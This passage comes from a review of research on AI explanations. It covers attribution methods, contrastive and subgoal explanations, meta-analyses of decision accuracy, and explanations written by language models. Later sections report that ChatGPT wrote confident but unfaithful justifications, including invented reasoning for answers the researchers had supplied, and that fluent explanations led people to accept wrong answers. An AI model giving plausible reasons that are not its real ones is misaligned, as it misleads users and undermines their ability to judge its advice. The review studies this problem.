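This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative for a particular model. For linear models, most methods identify the model correctly. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models in one very simple family of curved models. In experiments with neural networks on eight standard data sets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method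 did much better than guessing on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a related impossibility result for much simpler functions, with a single group of correlated features. It also shows that scores for whole groups of features can succeed where scores for individual features fail.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model many times. To show how temperature affects tonight's advice, the software could enter the same meal at every temperature from 15 to 30 °C. This would directly answer the question about the system, but the patient still wouldn't know which dose was right.

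### Supplying the system, the purpose or the reason

In two experiments described earlier, people received an explanation of the whole system. The short apartment-price formula helped people predict the model's output, but seeing a formula made them worse at correcting one of the model's errors. MediBot's tutorial improved satisfaction less than its weekly explanations did, but satisfaction ratings don't show which kind of explanation would help people predict a system or catch its mistakes.

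Another possibility is to explain what a piece of advice is for. Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, tested this in a computer game in which players run a restaurant kitchen and have to deliver several meals on time. A simulated manager recommended each next step. The explanations came in three versions:

| Version | Example |
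|---|---|
| Advice only | Chop the tomato. |
| Causal links | Chop the tomato for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal. |
| Subgoal | Chop the tomato for the salad meal. |

The causal-link version listed what the step would make possible, and the subgoal version named the meal the step was for. The manager was always right for some players, while about 15% of its recommendations to others were poor, and players knew this could happen. The analysis included 105 people in seven groups of 15, one of which had no manager.

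When the manager was unreliable, players who saw subgoals avoided more of the bad advice than players who saw the other two versions, without rejecting more of the good advice. The difference was significant in one of the two games. Causal links did not help in the same way, and players who saw them had the longest delays when the manager was unreliable. In a final game without a manager, the two groups that had seen subgoals had the shortest delays.

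Subgoals fit the argument about the reader's knowledge. Players could see which meals were due and when, so they could judge whether working on the salad now made sense. A list of three possible meals was less useful because at least one might be due soon.

But the test favoured subgoals. The researchers created poor advice by replacing the correct step with one for a different meal that was due later. The subgoal named that meal, which made the mistake obvious. The subgoal would have been less helpful if the manager had chosen the right meal but recommended the wrong step. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because each group had only 15 people.

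### Aiming at a likely mistake

An explanation can also focus on what the reader probably has wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had 628 people choose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional characters. The AI recommended pilates for one character, Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

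A one-sided explanation listed all the reasons for pilates, including its intensity and the option to do it indoors and in groups. A contrastive explanation compared pilates with resistance training: many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility.

To produce the contrast, the researchers built two scoring models. Both rated each exercise by how well it fitted a character's fitness, goals and preferences. One learned its weights from the choices of an exercise scientist, the other from the choices of laypeople. The lay model predicted the most likely wrong answer. The software then compared the two exercises on each dimension:

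expert weight × fit of the recommended exercise − expert weight × fit of the likely wrong answer

A positive result counted in favour of the recommendation, and a negative one in favour of the alternative. The explanation covered only the dimensions on which the two exercises differed. A language model turned the result into prose and added facts about exercise.

Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with support and five more alone. The table shows how well they did in the last five, adjusted for how they had done in the first five.

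| Support during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Advice with a one-sided explanation | 39% |
| Advice contrasted with a random exercise | 41% |
| Advice contrasted with the person's own choice, after they had chosen | 43% |
| Advice contrasted with the predicted wrong choice | 47% |

People who had seen the predicted wrong choice got on average about 0.4 more of the five tasks right than people who had seen one-sided explanations (standardised mean difference 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60; p = .02 after correction for multiple tests). Their advantage over people who had seen a random contrast was smaller (p = .09), so it is less certain that predicting people's mistakes helped. Any contrast is also shorter than a one-sided explanation and makes people consider two options, which may account for some of the improvement.

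Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the 2021 diagnosis, because both kinds of explanation gave underlying reasons, such as how pilates improves flexibility. One-sided explanations did not significantly improve people's skill compared with no AI, although the estimate was positive. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which AI recommendations with informative explanations did not improve people's skill. So to improve skill, an explanation may have to give reasons that address something the reader would otherwise get wrong.

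The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI support. This could make those groups look better in comparison with the group without AI. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more reliable because the same exclusion criteria applied to both.

People followed the AI's wrong advice 58% of the time with both kinds of explanation, so better skill did not protect them while they had its help. But when the AI was wrong, the contrastive explanation compared its recommendation with an even worse exercise, so neither exercise was the right answer. A contrast with the right answer might have worked better, but a system that knew the right answer would presumably have recommended it.

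The participants were online workers who took the final test immediately, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasts or whether professionals would learn the same way. It also measured how well people chose exercises, not how well they predicted the AI. An explanation can therefore teach people about the subject even if they learn little about how the system works.

### Whether single explanations add up

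These results give some support to a natural reply to the 2021 argument, that a person who reads a correct explanation every evening may eventually learn the general pattern, even though one explanation isn't enough to teach it. Participants in the exercise study read 14 explanations of single decisions, and some got better at new decisions. People who saw a second anchor could also predict more cases than they could after the first.

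A patient who has learned a correct rule for each factor in the insulin system still can't predict its advice when the factors conflict. Suppose each of the six factors is either past its threshold or not, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Three factors lower the dose and three raise it, so they conflict when at least one on each side is past its threshold. This happens in (2³ − 1) × (2³ − 1) = 49 combinations, so the patient can predict the advice for at most 15 of the 64. The insulin experiments showed only three factors at a time, so conflicts would have been less common there.

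One simple principle might settle all 49 conflicts, for example a ranking that always puts exercise first, then temperature, and so on. If the system follows such a principle, explaining the whole system saves people a great deal of learning. If it doesn't, a short explanation of the whole system will be inaccurate, and people may learn more from explanations of well-chosen single cases.

Everyday use may not provide those cases. A patient who never exercises in hot weather will read many explanations without learning what the system does when they exercise on a hot evening, and may first need to know this on holiday. Designers could instead pick practice cases that involve conflicts.

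### Reasons that are not the system's own

Adding a causal explanation to each rule would make explanations more informative, but a correct account of cause and effect could still misstate why the system gave its advice. Suppose a system trained on patients' records recommends less insulin on days with exercise because the patients in those records happened to eat smaller dinners on those days. A writer who doesn't know this adds that exercise lowers blood glucose. The statement is correct, and the patient finds it convincing. But a patient who exercises and then eats a large dinner might get too little insulin, and the explanation wouldn't indicate why.

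Afroogh and colleagues see this kind of mismatch as a basic problem with after-the-fact explanations. They argue that if a simpler model reproduced a complex one perfectly, nobody would need the complex model explained, so the simpler model must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have subject experts check the system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This would show how reliable the system is, but a patient would still have to decide whether to follow tonight's advice. Their argument is also weaker for single decisions, since a rule can be exactly right about one case without reproducing the whole model.

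For some purposes, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the system reached its recommendation. Correct medical knowledge, like the prescribing rules in the antidepressant study, is useful either way. A false explanation of how the system works matters more when people use it to predict what the system will do next, or to judge whether to trust it with an unusual patient.

A fluent reason can also support bad advice. In the exercise study, people chose correctly 14% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 29% on the same tasks without AI. Guessing among the seven options would also have given about 14%. The study had no group that saw the advice alone, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the explanations. But the software generated reasons for wrong exercises as well as right ones, and many of the reasons for wrong ones must have sounded sensible, because the researchers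 had designed the AI's mistakes to be plausible.

Designers could separate the two kinds of information, putting the condition the system used on one line and what doctors know about exercise and insulin on another. They could also test whether the story fits the system by changing the factor it mentions and checking whether the advice changes. In the imagined case, however, the adviser would pass this test because its advice does depend on exercise. People would discover that the reason is wrong only by looking more closely at the training records, or at patients who exercise and eat large dinners.

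## Whether explanations improve decisions

Understanding, trust and reliance matter to a patient mainly because they affect the dose the patient ends up taking. Task performance, the share of correct final decisions, measures that result. To judge an explanation by it, researchers need something to compare it with, and they have three options:

| People with explained advice, compared with | What the difference shows |
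|---|---|
| People working alone | What the advice and the explanation add together |
| People with plain advice | What the explanation adds |
| The system working alone | What the person adds |

To measure the effect of an explanation, a study must compare explained advice with the same advice given without an explanation. In the experiment on fat in photographed meals, people with explained advice scored 28 percentage points higher than people working alone, but only 6 points higher than people with plain advice. Reporting only the first comparison would attribute to the explanations the 22 points that came from the advice itself.

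A stricter standard is complementary performance, which means that a person and a system make more correct decisions together than either would alone. If they don't, the better of the two could have done at least as well alone.

### What explanations add to plain advice

The most direct evidence comes from Haag's 2026 meta-analysis, which combines results from 27 articles and gives more weight to the more precise results. It includes only experiments in which separate groups made decisions that were either right or wrong, with any explanation shown while they decided. It excludes experiments in which people only predicted a model's output.

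| Explained advice compared with | Participants | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | About 4,600 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Plain advice | About 7,700 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the standard deviation of individual scores is 10 percentage points, 0.52 means about five more correct decisions in 100, and 0.09 means about one more. The two figures come from partly different studies, so the difference between them is not the exact effect of advice without explanations, but most of the improvement clearly comes from the advice.

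One more correct decision in every 110 could still be worth having. A patient who takes insulin at three meals a day would make about ten more correct decisions a year. If each explanation took ten seconds to read, the patient would spend about 18 minutes reading for each additional correct decision.

Some results differed from the average. According to Haag's summaries, visitors to an art festival judged more accurately whether mushrooms were edible when an app highlighted the relevant parts of the picture. In an investment game by Bauer and others, explanations sometimes led people to rely too much on wrong predictions, and they did worse than people with plain advice. But such exceptions seem to be few. When Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 comparisons with plain advice, the remaining results varied little more than they would by chance, and the estimate was 0.10.

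Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Typical problems were papers that didn't describe how they had assigned people to groups, and researchers who excluded participants afterwards. Of the 33 studies in the 27 articles, 17 had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. For explained against plain advice, the estimates were:

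| Risk of bias | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Explanations seemed to help more in the less reliable studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer significant (−0.01 to 0.15, p = .06). The two estimates are almost the same, so the loss of significance changes little. Both are compatible with a negligible or small benefit and make a large one unlikely. Haag's ratings were also fairly lenient. A study still counted as low-risk if its only weakness was that the researchers had not published a plan beforehand, so some researchers may have chosen which results to report.

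Schemmer and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, from 2022, also found that people did better with explained advice than with no advice, but it found no effect of explanations compared with predictions alone. Haag thinks nine articles were too few to detect such a small effect. The two analyses are not independent, because they share some articles and Haag took some missing statistics from the earlier one.

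### No separate figure for rules

The studies do not show that any one kind of explanation improves decisions more than the others. Compared with plain advice, the estimated effect was 0.11 for feature attribution (0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the effect of feature attribution is statistically significant, but its interval is also much narrower than the other two, and the differences between the three could easily be due to chance (p = .49). The interval for examples includes both a useful benefit and a noticeable harm, as might be expected given how much studies of examples disagree.

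Haag does not estimate the effect of rules separately. Haag counted anchors, which are a type of rule, as counterfactuals on the grounds that the two serve a similar purpose, although only a counterfactual states a change that would alter the output. The contrastive rules from the insulin study went into the same category. If rules and counterfactuals affected decisions in opposite directions, an average near zero would hide both effects. Haag's appendix correctly reports that the insulin study found no significant difference between advice with and without explanations, but the introduction does not.

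*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) tested rules directly. It compared people who worked alone, people who saw an AI's prediction and people who saw a prediction with an explanation. According to Haag, the explanations were rules called anchors, and the participants predicted people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Seeing predictions tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that the rules helped further. People could tell to some extent when a prediction was wrong, and the rules did not significantly change that. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of people's accuracy.

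The insulin and loan experiments also compared rules with plain advice and found no significant improvement in accuracy. Three such results make a large benefit from rules unlikely, at least for laypeople who read one rule at a time, but they can't rule out a small benefit.

Haag uses cognitive fit theory to interpret the finding that no type of explanation performed best. The theory holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. A counterfactual might suit someone exploring what to change about a loan application, but slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure how well each explanation suited its task, so it doesn't test the theory.

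### What a null result in a small study means

An average effect of 0.09 is far too small for most experiments to detect. The number of people a study needs in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true standardised mean difference. The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 from a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. The formula gives:

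| True difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.02 | 15 |
| 0.52 (explained advice against none) | 58 |
| 0.16 (the top of Haag's interval for explained against plain advice) | 613 |
| 0.09 (explained against plain advice) | About 1,940 |

The insulin experiment on decisions had about 15 people in each group. If its explanations helped by the average amount, it had only about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference, compared with 5% if they had no effect. A non-significant result was almost equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to favor one possibility over the other. It is evidence only against very large effects, because with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

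Significant results from small studies are unreliable too. With 15 people in each group, two averages must differ by about 0.75 standard deviations to reach significance, which is eight times the average effect of 0.09. If the true effect is near that average, any significant result from a study this small will greatly exaggerate it, and about a quarter of such results would have the wrong sign. This is one more reason to doubt the difference of 1.36 that the 2022 meta-analysis lists for examples in the insulin task.

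Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by having each person make more decisions. Luck then has less influence on individual scores, so scores vary less and the same gain in accuracy becomes a larger standardised difference. Researchers can also test everyone's skill beforehand. If those scores correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them cuts the number needed by about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), to roughly 990 in each group, which is still more than most experiments in this field have had in total.

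However, the figure of 0.09 is an average over many tasks, and a researcher may have good reason to expect a larger effect from a particular explanation. A study with 60 people in each group is a fair test of an explanation expected to raise accuracy by half a standard deviation, but it is too small to be a good test of whether explanations have any effect.

### Beating both the person and the system

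Complementary performance, where people and AI together do better than either alone, is rarer than improvement over people working alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by a standardised mean difference of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, this loss was 0.27.

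When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by an effect size of 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same procedure, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

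| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A rough calculation shows how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. Suppose people and the AI make mistakes independently, and people always settle on one of the two answers. For birds, both are right in 0.81 × 0.73 = 59% of cases, and exactly one is right in 36%. People reached 90% accuracy, so they must have picked the right answer in 86% of the cases where only one was right (31/36). For hotel reviews, both are right in 40% of cases and exactly one in 48%. People reached 69% accuracy, so they picked the right answer in about 60% of the cases where only one was right. If they had always sided with the AI, they would have been right in 69% of those cases and 73% overall.

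To produce complementary performance on the hotel reviews, an explanation would have to raise that 60% above 69%. That would mean helping people recognise the minority of disagreements in which they were right and the AI was wrong.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. They conclude that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations and confidence. This evidence is weaker than Haag's because it compares experiments that had explanations with experiments that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and systems. Haag compared explanations with plain advice within experiments, so both groups did the same task. Explanations nevertheless made little difference on average in each meta-analysis.

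Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI improved on people alone were more likely to be published, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. They also used the better average, the person's or the AI's, as the standard. When the two are close, chance helps decide which is ahead, so this standard is slightly too demanding and makes losses look slightly larger.

Complementary performance is possible without explanations. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who judged beer reviews achieved it with only the system's advice and its confidence. Complementary performance is also not always the right goal. Where the law requires a person to decide, any improvement over that person's unaided decisions is useful. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes.

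### When checking costs less than solving

In their influential 2023 paper *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's advice. Describing how the system reached its answer is not enough. In most decision tasks, they say, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify, so explanations seldom help and complementary performance is rare.

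Verification must also be worth the effort. Suppose that solving a task alone takes effort s, checking the advice takes effort v, the advice is wrong with probability e, and acting on wrong advice costs L. To keep things simple, assume that people who solve the task always get it right and people who check always notice a mistake. Their options are:

| What the person does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
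| Follows the advice without checking | eL |
| Solves the task and ignores the advice | s |
| Checks the advice and solves the task if it is wrong | v + es |

Checking the advice is better than solving the task unaided if v < (1 − e)s, and better than following the advice blindly if v < e(L − s), where v is the time a check takes, s is the time solving takes, e is how often the advice is wrong, and L is the effort, in seconds, that people would give up to avoid a mistake. Suppose s is 60 seconds, e is 20% and L is 200 seconds. Following blindly then loses the equivalent of 40 seconds on average through mistakes. Checking takes v + 12 seconds on average, because people have to solve the task themselves when the advice is wrong, so it is the best option only if v is less than 28 seconds. An explanation that cuts the time for a check from 40 seconds to 20 will therefore change what a sensible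 person does, but one that cuts it from 58 seconds to 40 will not, even though it saves almost as much time.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this reasoning in five experiments for their 2023 paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Checking a marked route is much quicker than finding one through a large maze.

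The researchers separately varied the effort needed to check the advice and the reward for a correct answer. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, but made little difference when it was easy and people could find the exit themselves. Explanations that took more effort to read helped less. People also followed wrong advice less often when they could earn more for a correct answer, which corresponds to a larger L. People therefore seem to accept wrong advice at least partly because they decide that checking isn't worth the trouble, and not simply because they can't help deferring to a machine.

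The account can't be proven wrong if someone responds to every failed explanation by saying that checking must have been too hard. The experiments avoid this problem because they directly changed how hard checking was. To apply the account properly to other tasks, researchers would need to measure how long a check takes, with and without the explanation, before looking at the decisions.

The account also predicts the disappointing result for insulin advice, because the system's rule doesn't help a patient check the dose if they don't know the correct threshold.

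An explanation can also help without letting people verify the answer. Examples of the system's past mistakes can warn people without proving that the advice is wrong. Explanations can improve later decisions too, as the contrastive explanations about exercise did, and an account that considers only the current decision leaves out that benefit.

### Making people think first

If people skip explanations because reading them takes effort, designers can make explanations easier to read or harder to skip. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to prevent skipping in their 2021 paper *To Trust or to Think*. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where it refers to prompts that interrupt a quick judgement and make a doctor reconsider.

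The 199 participants chose substitute ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. In one design, people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, which gave them time to think. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, as in most systems.

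The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary advice accompanied by an explanation but did not eliminate it, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Waiting and answering twice also take time, which a nurse with many patients may not have.

On average, the designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't, so those who most need a push to think may gain least from it. Thinking longer can't supply missing knowledge, so someone who doesn't know which foods contain carbohydrates won't find out while waiting for the AI's suggestion.

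A designer could limit the drawbacks by interrupting people only when the system's confidence is low or the stakes are high. This would miss the system's high-confidence mistakes, which people followed most often in some of the other experiments.

### Clinicians and a real insulin system

Insulin advice has also been tested more realistically than in 2021. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, studied a neural network that recommends doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used it since December 2022. Unlike the imaginary adviser in the 2021 study, it recommends a number of units, and its users are clinicians.

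The explanation lists the ten factors, such as yesterday's dose or a blood glucose reading, that contributed most to a recommendation. It is a form of feature attribution that also scores pairs of factors. For example, a high glucose reading after a reduced dose can count for more than the two factors would separately.

Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with both that dose and an explanation of it. At least a week passed between stages. The researchers measured each clinician's error as the difference between the dose the clinician chose and the dose three specialists had recommended.

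| Measure | No AI | Plain advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Explained advice improved performance significantly over no AI (p < .01), but it was not significantly better than plain advice, and plain advice was not significantly better than no AI. He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that plain recommendations contributed little and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. Their figures don't support that contrast, since plain advice reduced the error by 0.13 units and adding the explanation reduced it by another 0.12.

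Neither step isolates the effect of AI, because all the clinicians saw the same patients under each condition, with the conditions in the same order. They had considered each patient twice before they saw an explanation. The researchers did not tell them that the cases were repeated, but a week may not be long enough to forget them, and practice can improve performance even without memory of particular patients. A group that dosed the same patients three times without AI would have shown how much repetition alone improved performance.

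The standard may also have favored the system. The system learned from doses that experts had prescribed, and the researchers judged clinicians by their agreement with experts, so moving closer to the system's recommendation would tend to reduce a clinician's error. The experiment did not address whether the patients' blood glucose would have been better controlled.

Only the four junior clinicians, with one to three years of experience, became significantly more accurate. The four senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence also rose. The added confidence may be harmless if their doses were already good, but it could make them less likely to question a bad recommendation.

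In a further test with ten patients, the researchers made the explanations faulty by randomly reassigning the scores to different factors, without the clinicians' knowledge. The benefit of the AI shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. So the clinicians were evidently reading the explanations, and simply showing them a list of factors was not enough to help. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, and faulty explanations give clinicians good reason to feel less confident, so it is unclear how much worse the doses became.

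The way He and colleagues improved their explanations creates another difficulty. After doctors reviewed early versions, the researchers added constraints so that the explanations would agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin dose before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3, and the glucose reading after lunch had risen. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason for less insulin, which makes no medical sense, while the constrained version counted it as a reason for more.

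The constraints changed the explanation method but not the dosing model. If the original explanation was wrong about the model, the correction made it more accurate. But if the model did lower the dose for that reason, the original explanation had exposed a dangerous fault, and the correction hid it from the clinician. Experts rated 74% of the items in the constrained explanations as fully correct, compared with 53% before, but they were judging whether each item made medical sense. The researchers could have tested which version described the model by changing the glucose reading and checking how the recommended dose changed.

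## Explanations written by language models

The researchers in Shanghai had to add constraints before their explanations agreed with medical knowledge. A language model usually sounds sensible without them, because it learned to write from text by people. To explain a lower dose of insulin, it might produce this:

"Take less insulin tonight. You plan 40 minutes of exercise, and anything over 20 minutes calls for a lower dose, because exercise lowers blood glucose. A lower dose also worked well last Tuesday, when you went for a run."

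This invented explanation contains a rule, a cause and an example. With older methods, each has a known origin. The software finds the rule by testing the system and takes the example from stored cases. A language model can write all three without testing or looking up anything. The threshold and the details about last Tuesday's patient may both be wrong, but the text would read just as smoothly.

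### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (how coherent and understandable an explanation seems) and utility (how much it helps people reach their goals). A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence and hide the reason for a failure.

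Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the factor it names and checking whether the advice changes. They can also add something that shouldn't matter, such as a remark that the patient would prefer a lower dose. If the remark changes the advice but the explanation still mentions only exercise, the explanation has left out a real reason. Neither test is perfect. For example, removing the exercise may change nothing because the patient's alcohol intake was also enough to lower the dose, even though exercise did play a part. The tests therefore need checking too, and the same work includes a framework for assessing their reliability on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

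*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the stated reasons for an answer can be from the real ones. The researchers needed explanations for both right and wrong answers, so they told ChatGPT the answer and asked why it was correct. For one question, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and gave population figures to support this, but the real reason for the answer was the researchers' instruction. The researchers report that these explanations were similar in nature to the ones ChatGPT produced when they simply asked the question.

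Someone checking a fact needs a way to tell a sound argument from an unsound one, though they may not need a faithful explanation.

### A written explanation or the search results

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared written explanations with the Wikipedia paragraphs they were based on. Eighty online participants each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a collection whose writers had used facts from Wikipedia to try to fool other people. The explanations came from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in mid-2023. The researchers gave the model ten paragraphs for each claim and asked whether the claim was true. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% without the paragraphs.

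People were right 59% of the time with no help, 74% with the explanation and 73% with the ten paragraphs. The explanation was much faster to use, at 1.0 minutes per claim compared with 2.5. But the averages hide a large difference between claims that the model judged correctly and claims that it got wrong:

| What people saw | Correct when the model's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
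|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One argument for each answer | 73% | 56% |

People given wrong explanations did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

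In the last condition, people saw one text arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false. This made them less likely to repeat the model's errors but less accurate when its verdict would have been right, because ChatGPT could write a convincing case for the wrong side. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. He ranked fifth, but the supporting text repeated "third" and attributed it to Wikipedia.

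The comparison between explanations and paragraphs is uneven because people who saw only the paragraphs never saw the model's verdict, so they had no wrong advice to follow. No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so some of the harm may have come from the verdict alone. The percentages are also imprecise, with only 16 people in each group.

Adding the paragraphs to the explanation didn't significantly improve accuracy, although people took 2.7 minutes per claim and evidently read them. Part of the problem may be that the explanation and the paragraphs depended on the same search. The model's verdict was right 80.4% of the time when the search had found all the necessary evidence, but 67.6% when some was missing. In those cases, people who checked the explanation against the paragraphs were relying on the same incomplete evidence as the model.

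### Sources and contradictions

Kim's experiment makes a fairer comparison because everyone saw the model's answer. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from an imaginary assistant called Theta. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Every participant saw each of these four combinations twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in the summer of 2024, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

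| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. Averaged across right and wrong answers, people answered correctly 44.5% of the time with nothing added, 47.7% with explanations and 52.6% with sources. Adding explanations to the sources lowered that last rate slightly, to 51.5%.

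People agreed with plain answers more often when the answers were wrong, probably because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the one that people already believed. The high rates of agreement with wrong answers therefore partly reflect people's own beliefs and would probably be lower for ordinary questions. This doesn't affect the comparison between explanations and sources, which used the same questions for both.

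Participants clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. When the answer was wrong and had no explanation, they clicked in 27.9% of cases, and their agreement was 10 points lower than without links. If the links influenced only the people who clicked, agreement among them must have fallen by about 36 points (10/0.279). That is possible, since 45 participants wrote that they had given a different answer when a source contradicted Theta. But others said that the presence of links alone made an answer more credible, which would be a poor reason to believe it. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found many inaccurate citations in AI search engines, and such links might do more harm than good.

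Explanations also discouraged people from asking follow-up questions. Of those who saw only a wrong answer, 65% asked one, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation. Participants rated the quality of Theta's justifications at 5.51 out of 7 for wrong answers and 5.52 for right ones, so they apparently couldn't tell a good justification from a bad one.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, but gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. But the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and the three questions where they occurred may have been easier to get right for other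 reasons.

The written comments Si's team collected also suggest that contradictions in an explanation help people reject wrong verdicts. When people had only the explanation and rejected a wrong verdict, 40.7% of the reasons they gave were contradictions in it. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about the death and burial of the judge Charles Evans Hughes false and then listed facts that confirmed it. When people also had the Wikipedia paragraphs, 63.5% of the reasons came from the paragraphs and 15.9% from contradictions in the explanation.

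A source or a contradiction can count against an answer. An ordinary rationale contains only the case for the answer, so a reader who knows little about the subject has nothing to weigh against it. The evidence is stronger for sources than for contradictions, because Kim's team controlled who saw sources.

### Confidence and deception

People could discount a doubtful explanation if they knew how likely the answer was to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, using a measure called expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

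ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose people are 90% confident about ten answers, of which six are right, and 60% confident about ten others, of which five are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 20 points.

With the models' ordinary explanations, this error was much larger for people than for the models, across different models and types of question. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' confidence was therefore a better guide to their accuracy than the impression people got from the explanations.

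Length may contribute to this. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred longer, more detailed explanations. They also note that companies often train language models on people's preferences, which would reward a model for writing such explanations even when the extra detail was wrong.

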